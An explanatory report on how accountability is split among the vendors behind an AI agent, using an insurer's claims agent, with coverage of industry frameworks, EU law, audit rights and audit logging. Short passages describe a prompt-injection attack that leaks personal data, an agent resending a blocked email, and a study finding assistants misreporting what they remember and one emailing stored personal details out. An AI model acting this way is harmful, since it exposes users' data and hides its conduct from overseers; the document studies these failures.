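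In 2024 thieves used stolen usernames and passwords to log in to customer accounts at Snowflake, a company that hosts large databases. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, reported that it and Snowflake had notified roughly 165 organizations that they might be affected. Malware on the computers of employees and contractors had collected the passwords, some as early as 2020, and many still worked. The accounts did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. The thieves took call and text records covering nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers. Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own systems.

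Customers were formally responsible for securing their logins, but Snowflake's design had made that harder. Users enrolled in multi-factor authentication individually, and administrators had no setting to require it of everyone until Snowflake added one in July 2024. The company then made multi-factor authentication the default for people signing in to accounts created from October 2024. In December it announced that it would phase out password-only sign-ins, originally by November 2025.

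The published division of duties made it fairly easy to say who was at fault in both cases, but it didn't prevent either theft. Snowflake responded by taking over part of a duty that many customers had neglected. An agent platform could do the same from the start by refusing password-only logins to its transcripts.

### One accountable party per component

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) extends the cloud model to AI. The coalition, an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, approved it on 26 May. The framework divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Every component within these layers should have exactly one *accountable* party, which answers for the result. Other parties may be *responsible*, meaning they do the work, or may only give support.

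The coalition gives the example of a prompt injection attack, in which instructions hidden in a text make a customer service chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for how vulnerable the model is to such attacks and for documenting that weakness. The cloud or platform provider is accountable for keeping clients' processes separate, and the application developer for the guardrails that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organization is accountable for deciding which data the chatbot could access. An investigator can then ask which layer's controls failed instead of looking for a single party to blame.

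The framework also shows how the division of duties differs across four kinds of service: finished applications, general AI platforms, agent platforms and bare infrastructure. On an agent platform, the customer owns the business layer, and the coalition marks the customer's part in the other four layers as "shared". The customer defines what the agent may do, chooses its tools and decides when a person must step in. The provider supplies the software that runs the agent's steps, a catalog of tools and the means for a person to override the agent.

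Under the rules that directly concern agent state, the application developer has to limit memory and retrieval to the minimum data the task needs. The deploying organization is accountable for the policy on which categories of information the agent may access or keep across sessions. The coalition warns that session state, including intermediate reasoning and tool-call history, may count as a record under data regulations. The organization's governance staff therefore have to decide whether session logs fall under a retention schedule, and platform providers have to offer adjustable controls for deleting them.

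The insurer would decide whether the agent should remember withdrawn claims, and the application developer would build the memory accordingly. But it isn't obvious who the application developer is, because both the insurer and the platform fit the coalition's definition, which covers anyone who integrates a model into a product, even if they only write prompts. The insurer wrote the claims instructions, and the platform wrote the program and the instruction for producing summaries.

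Accountability also depends on the type of service. If the insurer counts as the customer of an agent platform, the coalition makes the insurer accountable for the agent's standing instructions, including the rule about past refusals. If the insurer has bought a finished application, the application's developer is accountable for those instructions, even though the insurer wrote that rule.

### Whether "shared" breaks the rule

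The coalition's rule that one party be accountable can be reconciled with its column of cells marked "shared" if the rule applies to components and the label to whole layers. The coalition defines "shared" as both parties having "defined, complementary obligations". In the tables that break the layers into components, each of the 17 rows, on matters from user training to computing infrastructure, has exactly one party marked accountable, as the rule requires.

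Other parts of the framework are less consistent. The coalition grades agents from level 0, for those that only give information, to level 5, for those that make decisions across several domains on their own. The insurer's agent books plumbers by itself and leaves only exceptions to people, which fits level 4. At that level the platform "assumes shared accountability" with the application developer for the agent's behavior. A table of required evidence lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers. In the table of service types, the provider's entry is "provider-managed" for every type, even bare infrastructure, where the customer is supposed to have full accountability.

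The one-owner rule does little to settle who is responsible for the insurer's memory stores, because none of the framework's tables has a row for them. One table assigns responsibility for the state of each kind of prompt. It gives "retrieved documents" to the customer on bare infrastructure and to the application developer in finished software, and marks them "shared" on a platform. Even if a stored summary counts as a retrieved document, the insurer shares responsibility only with its platform, not with a memory vendor that the platform hired. Another table makes the application developer accountable for "plugins and data connections", which could cover the link to the memory store but hardly its contents.

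### One owner for the whole agent

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), released on 22 June, also divides an agent into layers and roles but adds one party that answers for everything. It builds on the alliance's catalog of security measures, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), whose current version distributes 247 control objectives among five roles in the supply chain:

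- The *model provider* develops and distributes the model.
- The *orchestrated service provider* runs the platform that connects models to a business.
- The *application provider* builds the product that people use.
- The *cloud service provider* supplies the infrastructure.
- The *AI customer* uses the result.

Agent 3SRM divides duties between vendors and the deployer across ten layers. The companion paper, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), groups the layers into three domains: infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge (layers 1 to 3); agency, environment and execution (4 to 7); and governance and accountability (8 to 10). The alliance acknowledges that agents with persistent memory, or with tools run by other organizations, raise questions of responsibility that the original matrix did not cover.

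The new party is the *Agent Owner*, which bears ultimate accountability for all the agent's actions and cannot delegate it. In the running example, this would presumably be the insurer. It could have the platform write the summaries and the memory vendor store them, but it would still have to answer for the eleven-day delay.

The matrix's five supply-chain roles include no company that only hosts a memory or retrieval store. The memory vendor doesn't run the platform, and it provides more than bare infrastructure. To use the matrix, the insurer would first have to choose a role for the vendor, and that choice could change which controls apply. Some controls also have more than one owner. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* describes some as the model provider's, some as the customer's and some as shared. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for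 Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) address many instructions to model, platform and application providers together. For features that face end users, the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* tell auditors to verify which provider owns compliance, so auditors still have to establish ownership for each system.

The coalition's and the alliance's approaches resemble two strategies Bovens lists for the problem of many hands: judging each contributor separately, and holding the head of the chain to account. A list of component owners is more useful to an engineer who has to get something fixed, but the customer with the hole in her ceiling is better served by a single owner because she can't know that a memory vendor exists.

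The false summary also shows a weakness of dividing duties by component. Every component worked roughly as its operator intended, but no step compared the summary with the claims system. Because duties covered only existing components, no one was responsible for the missing check. With an Agent Owner, the insurer is responsible for the omission by default.

But an owner can only answer properly for what it can see and change. In June the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommended fitting security guidance to the layers each actor directly controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's draft *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) describes the Agent Owner's authority as depending on control points spread across all ten layers. In the insurer's case, other companies run many of those layers, so the insurer needs both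 a single owner accountable to outsiders and an agreed list of each company's duties.

### The insurer's duty table

The table below lists one accountable party for each duty in the insurer's case. The last column shows the nearest entry in the Coalition for Secure AI's framework.

| Duty | Accountable party | Who does the work or helps | Nearest published entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a past refusal leads to | Insurer | The platform applies the instruction | Standing instructions: customer |
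| Deciding what the agent may remember, and for how long | Insurer | The platform and memory vendor apply the limits | Rules on data categories: organization |
| Writing and testing the instruction for summaries | Platform | The model company documents how the model behaves | Orchestration prompts: agent platform |
| Checking a remembered refusal against the claims system | Insurer | The platform builds the check | None |
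| Storing summaries securely and deleting them on request | Platform | The memory vendor | None |
| Supplying the current claims manual | Insurer | The retrieval vendor indexes it | Retrieved documents: shared |
| Rebuilding the index without bringing back old pages | Platform | The retrieval vendor | Retrieved documents: shared |
| Giving notice before the model changes | Platform | The model company | Version disclosures: model provider |
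| Catching changes to a tool description | Platform | The booking firm announces them | Plugins and data connections: application developer |
| Keeping the visit record accurate | Booking firm | The insurer sends correct details | None |
| Setting how long logs last | Insurer | Each supplier offers an adjustable limit | Retention schedule: organization |
| Requiring a second proof of identity to open transcripts | Platform | The insurer enrolls its staff | Identity and access: organization |

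The second column lists only the insurer, the platform and the booking firm. The insurer has no contract with the memory vendor, so it could not enforce a duty assigned to that vendor, but the platform could. The GDPR's rule on sub-processors works the same way, but unlike the table, it does not cover the manual or the tool descriptions.

The insurer is responsible for the check against the claims system because only the insurer has accurate records. The coalition makes the organization accountable for identity and access, but the last row makes the platform responsible for requiring a second proof of identity from everyone. After the Snowflake thefts, this seems safer than relying on each client to switch it on.

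The table can serve as a basis for contract terms, but it has no legal force until the companies sign it. The coalition says its own framework likewise leaves penalties, liability and remedies to regulation and contracts. In Bovens' terms, such a framework identifies the actor but provides neither a forum nor consequences.

### What the EU requires in writing

The EU's AI Act makes some agreements of this kind compulsory. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and anyone who supplies the provider with an AI system, tools, services, components or processes. The provider is broadly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A hosted memory store would count as a service or component.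 The EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these contracts.

The paragraph exempts third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source license, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model. A programmer who publishes a free memory library doesn't need an agreement with the provider. A company that runs the same library as a paid service probably can't rely on the exemption, because the provider is buying hosting, not just downloading the code.

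The insurer probably can't rely on Article 25(4) for its claims agent, because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not handling claims for burst pipes. If the insurer used a similar agent to price health policies, Article 25(4) would apply to the system's provider, most likely the platform, and the insurer, as deployer, would benefit only indirectly. The insurer would become the provider itself if it put its name on the system or modified it substantially.

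Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 also amended the Act to delay the obligations for providers and deployers of high-risk systems. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) reports that the obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. The delay is meant to give standards bodies time to spell out how providers can comply. Parts of the Act already apply, and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows it taking full effect in 2028.

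In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, voluntary guidance for organizations that build or buy agents. Its four parts are to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. Under the second part, an organization allocates responsibilities among its own staff and settles the division with outside vendors, for instance in contracts, but it remains accountable for what its agents do. This is close to combining the alliance's Agent Owner role with a table of duties. *Securing Agentic AI*, a separate discussion paper on a Singapore government site, also describes agent security as a shared responsibility.

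An insurer in Singapore can therefore ignore the guidance without breaking a rule, and the binding rule in the EU may not cover an insurer's agent there. For the burst-pipe claim, both insurers depend mostly on what their vendors will agree to.

### Vendors as authors of the division

Critics of these models can point out that the companies selling the services largely decide how duties are divided. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) names Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors to its framework. *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained* (Pik, 2026) describes the four layers in a division of duties that Anthropic published in April: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment where the agent runs. In Pik's reading, the model provider is responsible for the first layer and the deployer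 for the other three.

Pik says of tool servers, "You approved the tool. You own the risk." He describes a security team that found 14 servers connected to its agents, three of which had issued updates in the previous week that nobody had reviewed. His company, Backslash, sells products for securing the three layers he assigns to the deployer, so it too has an interest in making deployers responsible for them.

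A home insurer can't rewrite a large model company's standard terms, an imbalance that Cobbe and colleagues also stress. After a failure, a vendor can point to the published division of duties, and its customer may learn only then that it had accepted a duty it couldn't perform.

Defenders of shared-responsibility models can reply that the division of duties mostly follows control. Capital One chose its firewall's permissions, and AWS could not have known which files the bank wanted the firewall to read. The documents also commit vendors to duties they might otherwise deny. The coalition makes model providers accountable for documenting known weaknesses and expects platforms to offer adjustable log retention. A customer too small to negotiate can still compare a vendor's terms with the published list and buy elsewhere. The division can also change, as it did at Snowflake, though only after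 the thefts, and a vendor's framework doesn't bind courts or regulators.

The reply is convincing where the customer has a setting to change, but much weaker for the memory store, where the insurer has none. Before accepting a duty, a deployer can check whether it has the means to carry it out. If it doesn't, the company that does should either take on the duty or give the deployer the means. The insurer would therefore ask the platform for a screen on which its claims staff can list, correct and delete summaries. If the platform refuses but allows long-term memory to be switched off, the insurer can still run the agent without it and have the agent look up past claims in the insurer's own system.

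## Getting the right to inspect a vendor

A screen listing the agent's summaries would show the insurer only what the platform built it to show. To find out whether the list is complete, or whether deleted entries still exist, somebody has to examine the memory vendor's systems or rely on a person who has. The insurer needs a contract that gives it this access. A regulator has powers under statute, and the customer can ask for her own data. An outside researcher has no right of access but can open an account and test the product.

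### Contract rights and certificates

Article 28(3)(h) of the GDPR requires every contract between a controller and a processor to include a right to inspect. The processor must give the controller all information needed to demonstrate compliance, and must allow and contribute to audits, including inspections, by the controller or an auditor the controller appoints. The insurer has this right against the platform, and each supplier further down the chain owes the same duties to the company that hired it.

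In 2024, Denmark's data protection regulator asked the EDPB how far down such a chain a controller has to look. The board answered in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) that the controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however low the risk. The processor should supply these details without being asked. So the insurer is supposed to know about the cloud company too, even though that company is probably beyond the insurer's accountability horizon.

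The controller must know which companies are in the chain and verify that each one offers sufficient guarantees. How thoroughly it must check depends on the risk. It may start with the information its processor provides, but must ask for more if that information looks incomplete or inaccurate. It does not have to collect every sub-processing contract, but it can demand a copy of any of them (the Commission's standard clauses let the processor black out business secrets), and it should have a process for checking a sample. The board warns that contract clauses alone cannot show that the parties do what they promised.

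For a burst-pipe claim, a light check before launch might have been enough. Once the customer complains, the insurer has a concrete reason to doubt what it knows about the memory store and should inspect it more closely.

In practice, a client that asks to inspect a vendor will probably receive a certificate. The EDPB accepts questionnaires, documents, public information, certificates, third-party audit reports and on-site audits as ways of checking a processor, and the choice depends on the circumstances. Vendors prefer the ones they can prepare once and send to everybody. A memory vendor with thousands of clients can't host thousands of inspections, and a visitor who browses the database for one client might see data about another client's customers.

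Vendors often offer a *SOC 2 report*, an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and any exceptions. The company writes the description of the system being examined, and the report doesn't cover features missing from that description. Many reports also leave out subcontractors' controls.

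For the memory store, the accountant might check that a sample of employees had permission to open the database, or that someone closed the ticket for each of a sample of deletion requests. Nobody doing these checks reads the summaries or has claims records to compare them with, so the entry "previous claim refused" could stay in the store through two years of clean reports. Testing processing integrity would not catch the problem either, because it concerns whether the system handles its inputs completely and accurately, and the memory vendor stored exactly the words it received. The report also wouldn't normally show how many derived copies exist, such as embeddings and cache entries, or which entries the search ranks first.

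A SOC 2 report is still useful against failures like the Snowflake thefts, because an accountant who tests logins may well notice that some lack a second proof of identity. But the report is evidence about security controls, and the insurer's problem was a sentence in a stored file.

### Statutory powers and DORA

A data protection authority doesn't need a contract to inspect a vendor. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, it can order a controller or processor to provide information, obtain access to the personal data it needs, and enter premises. It could therefore investigate the memory vendor directly, though it is unlikely to do so over a single minor case.

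Financial supervisors have a more systematic arrangement, which is the strongest precedent for agents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, investment firms, insurers above a minimum size and others. It covers information and communication technology (ICT) services whether or not they involve personal data, so an auditor acting under DORA could examine the retrieval vendor's index of the claims manual. Article 28 of the GDPR provides no basis for that inspection.

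Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for ICT services. The register also lists the subcontractors that effectively underpin any service supporting a *critical or important function*. This is broadly a function whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances or the continuity of its services. The supervisor can ask for the register at any time, so it could learn about the memory vendor before anything went wrong.

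Under Article 30, contracts that cover a critical or important function must give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and the right to copy important documents on site. Other contract terms may not limit these rights. If an inspection would affect other clients, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. Under a supplementary 2025 regulation on subcontracting, the same access rights should extend to subcontractors.

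The detailed rules also allow *pooled audits*, in which several firms using the same supplier jointly send one auditor. Ten insurers on the same agent platform could share the cost of an examination that none of them could afford or negotiate alone. Firms may also use certificates and the supplier's own audit reports, but for critical or important functions they may not rely on those alone over time.

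The insurer has to assess whether the claims agent reaches that threshold. An agent that takes in every storm claim probably does, since a breakdown after a storm would leave thousands of people waiting, but a pilot that handles one claim in fifty probably doesn't.

DORA's most unusual feature is direct supervision of suppliers. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a supplier as critical. According to the securities authority ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities combined the firms' registers, assessed how important and replaceable each supplier was, and heard the suppliers' objections. They designated 19 companies in November 2025. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among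 them.

Each designated company has a lead overseer, which can demand information, investigate, inspect and issue recommendations. A company that obstructs these inquiries risks a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but national supervisors can make financial firms stop using a supplier that ignores them, as a last resort.

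Oversight is thin so far. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* gives a staff of about 30 supervisors from 2026, fewer than two per company. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The overseers also look for resilience. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) mentions incident reporting, subcontracting and security among the procedures they can assess, and none of these would reveal a false statement about a customer.

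Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. On 2 December 2026, officials at a conference in Paris indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but Business Quarter reports no timetable. Suppliers can also apply for designation. If the model company joined, it would be directly supervised, as perhaps would the cloud company at the far end of the insurer's chain. The memory vendor between them would most likely still be too small to qualify. Financial firms remain responsible for their suppliers, so the insurer would need to do its own checks even on designated companies.

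### Access requests

The customer can't send an auditor to any of the organizations involved, but Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a copy of her personal data from the insurer. The insurer must also tell her why it uses the data, how long it plans to keep it and, for data that did not come from her, any available information about the source. It has one month to answer, which it can extend by two more for complex requests.

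She can also learn which companies received the data. In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21), a man asked Austria's postal company who had received his data, and it answered in general terms about trading partners and marketing. The Court of Justice held in January 2023 that a controller must name the actual recipients if the person asks. The controller may give categories of recipient instead only if it can't identify the recipients or can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The EDPB counts processors as recipients, so the insurer has to name the platform, the model company, the memory vendor and the booking firm if she asks.

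In another case, *Pankki S* (2023), the court held that a person can find out when and why their data was consulted, but usually not which employee consulted it. By the same reasoning, the customer could ask for the dates on which the agent fetched the summary. She would learn more about her eleven-day wait from those dates than from a list of companies.

The reply she usually gets may be less useful. An employee who answers her request will naturally open the claims system and send her what it shows, which is a withdrawal. That reply would be accurate but would omit the one record that led to the harm, because the insurer can reach the store holding it only through the platform. She would have to ask specifically for anything an AI agent has saved about her, and few policyholders would know to do that. If she wrote to the memory vendor directly, it would probably refer her back to the insurer,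 since a processor acts on its client's instructions.

### Testing from outside

Researchers without a vendor's cooperation can still act as users and record what the product returns. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this in *FORGETMENOT* with five consumer products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companionship app.

They invented two people with about 83 personal details each, in 11 categories including health, finances and family. They chose unusual values so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. In some accounts, a script mentioned the details in ordinary conversations without asking for them to be remembered. In others, it pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember" and asked for help with the text. The researchers deleted the chat history but left the saved memory in place. They then compared the memory page that users can open with the answers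 to "What do you remember about me?" and to a separate question about each detail. They also deleted everything in the accounts, waited 48 hours and asked again. The work took roughly 3,800 conversations in June and July 2026.

These are the results for the accounts trained on ordinary conversations. The last column gives the share of answers to direct questions that revealed the correct detail after full deletion.

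| Product | Details on the memory page | Details found by any of the three methods | Revealing answers after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 80.7% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | about 59% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | None | 39.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | None | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 31.3% | 0.6% |

On average, asking about each detail separately uncovered 21 percentage points more than the memory pages did, and 19 points more than the general question. Claude's memory page showed as many details as the separate questions uncovered. Gemini's zero applies only to this test. When texts had been pasted in, 7.9 percent of its answers to direct questions still revealed a detail after deletion.

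Asking an agent what it has stored is also unreliable. In one exchange, Copilot replied to a direct question that it had no birth date for the user, then gave the date when the prompt was reworded. Gemini, the only tested product that would send emails by itself, put 71 percent of the details into a message to an outside recipient at least once, although none of them appeared in the current conversation.

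Jarin and colleagues inferred what was stored from how the products behaved, so they couldn't be sure where a detail came from. A detail that survives deletion of the chat history might be in a hidden profile or in a copy of the chat that the deletion missed. They used free accounts and only two invented people, and they warn that the products keep changing. Vendors also affect what outsiders can test. Grok's bot detection blocked the script, Mistral's free tier allowed too few messages a day, and Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their memory features during the study. We can learn little about the claims agent from the percentages, because none of the five is a platform built for insurers, but the method carries over well.

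Even an accurate memory page would have limits. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of AI companions, points out that users who can see a store at all see only its contents at that moment, not what the system has discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry.

The insurer could run a similar test on its own agent. It would invent a policyholder and have her report a leak, withdraw the claim, and open a new one some weeks later. Because the insurer wrote the history, it would recognize a false summary immediately. One trial would probably have found nothing, since the platform's instruction had worked in thousands of other conversations. The insurer would need hundreds of invented customers whose histories included withdrawals, partial payments and misunderstandings.

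### Assessors inside an AI company

Since autumn 2026, a few outside assessors have had much better access than any user. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms quoted in a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified.

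METR's first published assessment under close access shows how much a redaction right can matter. METR assessed how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. The assessors could freely share their highest-level conclusions, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

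Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment. This right was broader than the one in the October terms, perhaps because the work had begun in August. Readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but they know they are doing so, whereas a SOC 2 report does not alert readers to what its author left out.

Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to have expertise in assessing advanced models and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

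Anthropic invited these assessors to examine the risk from its models and its own practices, not to check a home insurer's stored summaries. The insurer can still borrow the terms for its own auditor, in particular redaction categories written down beforehand and the auditor's freedom to disclose that something is missing.

### Clauses to ask for, and what to do after a refusal

The insurer has the most leverage before it signs its contract with the platform. The clauses below go in that contract, and the platform then has to obtain the same rights from its own suppliers.

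| Clause | Gap it closes | Fallback if the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A current list of every company that holds agent state, with what each one holds | A list of direct suppliers omits the cloud company | Refuse authorization for any company the platform won't name |
| Reading and exporting every stored entry about a named customer, including entries that the normal screen omits | Certificates don't cover contents | Keep the memory in a database that the insurer runs |
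| Audit rights over the search index, tool descriptions and standing instructions | The GDPR covers only personal data | Save dated copies of the manual and the tool descriptions |
| Access for the insurer, its auditor and its supervisor, at the platform and at the memory vendor | The insurer has no contract with the memory vendor | Join a pooled audit with other clients |
| The full SOC 2 report, with exceptions and excluded subcontractors | A badge on a website shows neither | Send a questionnaire about the excluded parts |
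| Permission to run invented customers through the agent | Terms of service may ban automated tests | Have employees run a smaller number by hand |
| Redactions only in listed categories, which the auditor may disclose | A clean report may hide a gap | Treat the affected finding as unproven |
| Help with access requests within ten days | The insurer's own deadline is one month | Export the customer's entries regularly and search the export |

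A vendor is more likely to attach conditions to an audit than to refuse one. It might allow one audit a year, at the client's expense, after thirty days' notice and only if the certificate leaves a question unanswered. Those conditions are tolerable for a routine check, but after an incident, logs could expire during the notice period. The insurer should therefore insist on an exception that lets it inspect within a few days.

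If the platform refuses all inspection, the insurer can't just accept the risk. A processor contract without the audit term breaches Article 28, and DORA requires a contract for a critical or important function to include the access rights. The EDPB also counts only the guarantees that the processor can demonstrate to the controller's satisfaction. If only the memory vendor refuses, the insurer can object to that vendor and ask the platform to use another, or to connect the agent to a store on the insurer's own machines. If the insurer hosts the store, it has to secure and maintain it, which a small insurer may do worse than the vendor.

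The booking firm, by contrast, is a separate controller, so it owes the insurer no audit under Article 28. Because it mainly sends plumbers, it may not count as an ICT supplier under DORA either. If it declines to open its visit records, the insurer can send it less data, sharing only the postcode while the firm finds a plumber and the photographs after the plumber has accepted the job.

The insurer should keep a written record of what it requested, what the vendor refused and why it judged any substitute good enough. If a customer sues for compensation after a security failure, the controller has to prove that it protected the data appropriately, and a vendor's old certificate is unlikely to be enough.

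## Keeping records that let an agent's action be reconstructed

A right to inspect is of little use if the logs expire before the auditor arrives, or if nobody recorded what the auditor needs. In 2023, the logs that revealed an intrusion into Microsoft's email service came only with a more expensive license. When an agent works across several companies, no single company's log is enough to explain what happened. To find out why the agent put the customer's claim in the review queue, an outsider has to join log entries from several companies into a *trace*, which follows one task across the systems it touched.

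### What the record has to contain

The model's output depends on the text it receives, so the most useful record is the exact text it received at each step. Someone who has this record can send it to the same model again without the words "previous claim refused" and see whether the agent now books a plumber. Outputs vary between runs, so one repetition proves little, but a hundred runs with those words and a hundred without would show fairly clearly whether they caused the delay. The test needs the same model with the same settings, and the model company may have retired that version by then.

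| Item to record | What it helps to explain | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context, including standing instructions | What information the model had | Platform |
| Model version and settings | Whether a new model changed the agent's behavior | Platform and model company |
| Memory entries fetched, with their dates and sources | Where the refusal came from | Platform and memory vendor |
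| Passages fetched, with the edition of each document | Which page of the manual applied | Platform and retrieval vendor |
| Tool descriptions as they stood | Whether their wording steered the agent | Platform |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent did outside the platform | Platform and tool server |
| Human approvals and reviews | Who agreed to what, and what they saw | Insurer |

It is easy to record the wrong version of a tool description. Since July, a tool server using MCP has been able to state how long its list of tools stays valid, and the platform may reuse a saved copy until then. The description in the model's context can therefore be older than the server's current one. Only the platform knows which version it sent to the model, so it has to save that version.

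A record of human approval needs more than the approver's name. The IAPP lists what counts as evidence that a deployer supervises a high-risk system: the named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers a review, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes a sample log from an email agent, with the rule for consulting a person, a model's judgement that the rule applied, and the reason for that judgement. The sample is an illustration that the paper does not evaluate, but a similar log at the insurer would have put the rule about past refusals next to the summary that triggered it, and a claims handler could have spotted the mistake on the first day.

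### Five conditions for a defensible audit

In April 2026, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what an auditor needs in order to reach a verdict on an agent's action. They use "accountability" more narrowly than Bovens, for the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility, without a forum or consequences. *Auditability* is the property of a system that makes this possible. They write the verdict as

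V = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

where *s* is the action, *c* the circumstances in which the agent took it, *ν* the finding that it complied with a stated policy or violated it, *r* the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* the protection of the evidence against tampering. Each part depends on one condition.

**Action recoverability** concerns *s*. It can be measured by the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and by the share of required fields kept for each recorded action. A log that includes a database query but omits the search terms and the result scores well on the first metric and badly on the second. A high average can also hide an important gap. If the claim involved five actions with four required fields each, and the only missing field is the text of the manual pages that the search returned, then all five actions are in the record and 95 percent of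 the fields are kept, but the missing text may be what explains the agent's action.

**Lifecycle coverage** concerns *c* and includes retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent sends a modified version after a person approves. A record of the final email alone can't show whether the agent worked around the rule. Company boundaries make such gaps more likely, because a retry that the platform counts as one operation may look to the memory vendor like two unrelated requests. If a phase is missing from the record, either it didn't happen or nobody recorded it. Telling these apart may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, and Nian and colleagues treat this as an open measurement problem.

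**Policy checkability** concerns *ν*. Checking a rule by computer has three possible results: comply, violate, and undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that the result is undecidable if the rule depends on a field that is missing from every step that could settle the matter, however many events the log contains. Suppose the insurer requires the claims system to confirm a past refusal before a claim may go to review because of it. If the platform's log has a field for that check and the field reads "not performed", the agent violated the rule. If the log has no such field, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent complied.

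**Responsibility attribution** concerns *r*. The usual chain runs from a user through an agent to a tool and the service behind it, and logs often record only the last link. In the insurer's case, the chain also runs back in time. The queue entry leads to the insurer's instruction and to the stored summary, but the summary doesn't identify the conversation it came from. Even with a perfect log of this year's fetch, the memory vendor could be unable to trace the chain back any further.

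**Evidence integrity** concerns *σ*. The other four conditions depend on it because a company that can edit its log undetected can fabricate any of the answers above. Nian and colleagues grade protection from level 0, where nobody can detect a change, to level 3, where a digital signature lets a third party check the record without trusting the system that made it. Only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

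A system counts as auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on each of the main metrics. Nian and colleagues don't say what the thresholds should be, so two auditors could use the same definition and disagree about the same platform. Their "Auditability Card" is easier to use. It has five questions that match the five conditions, and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing or detached. The insurer could send the card to the platform before signing, and ask it to answer the questions for its suppliers too.

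### What has been measured

Nian and colleagues support their argument with results from three tools of their own. The first scans code before it runs. In six well-known open-source agent projects, it produced 617 security findings. It classed 269 of these as critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The findings don't measure auditability directly, but they are relevant to it because a log of tool calls is poor evidence if the tools don't check their input.

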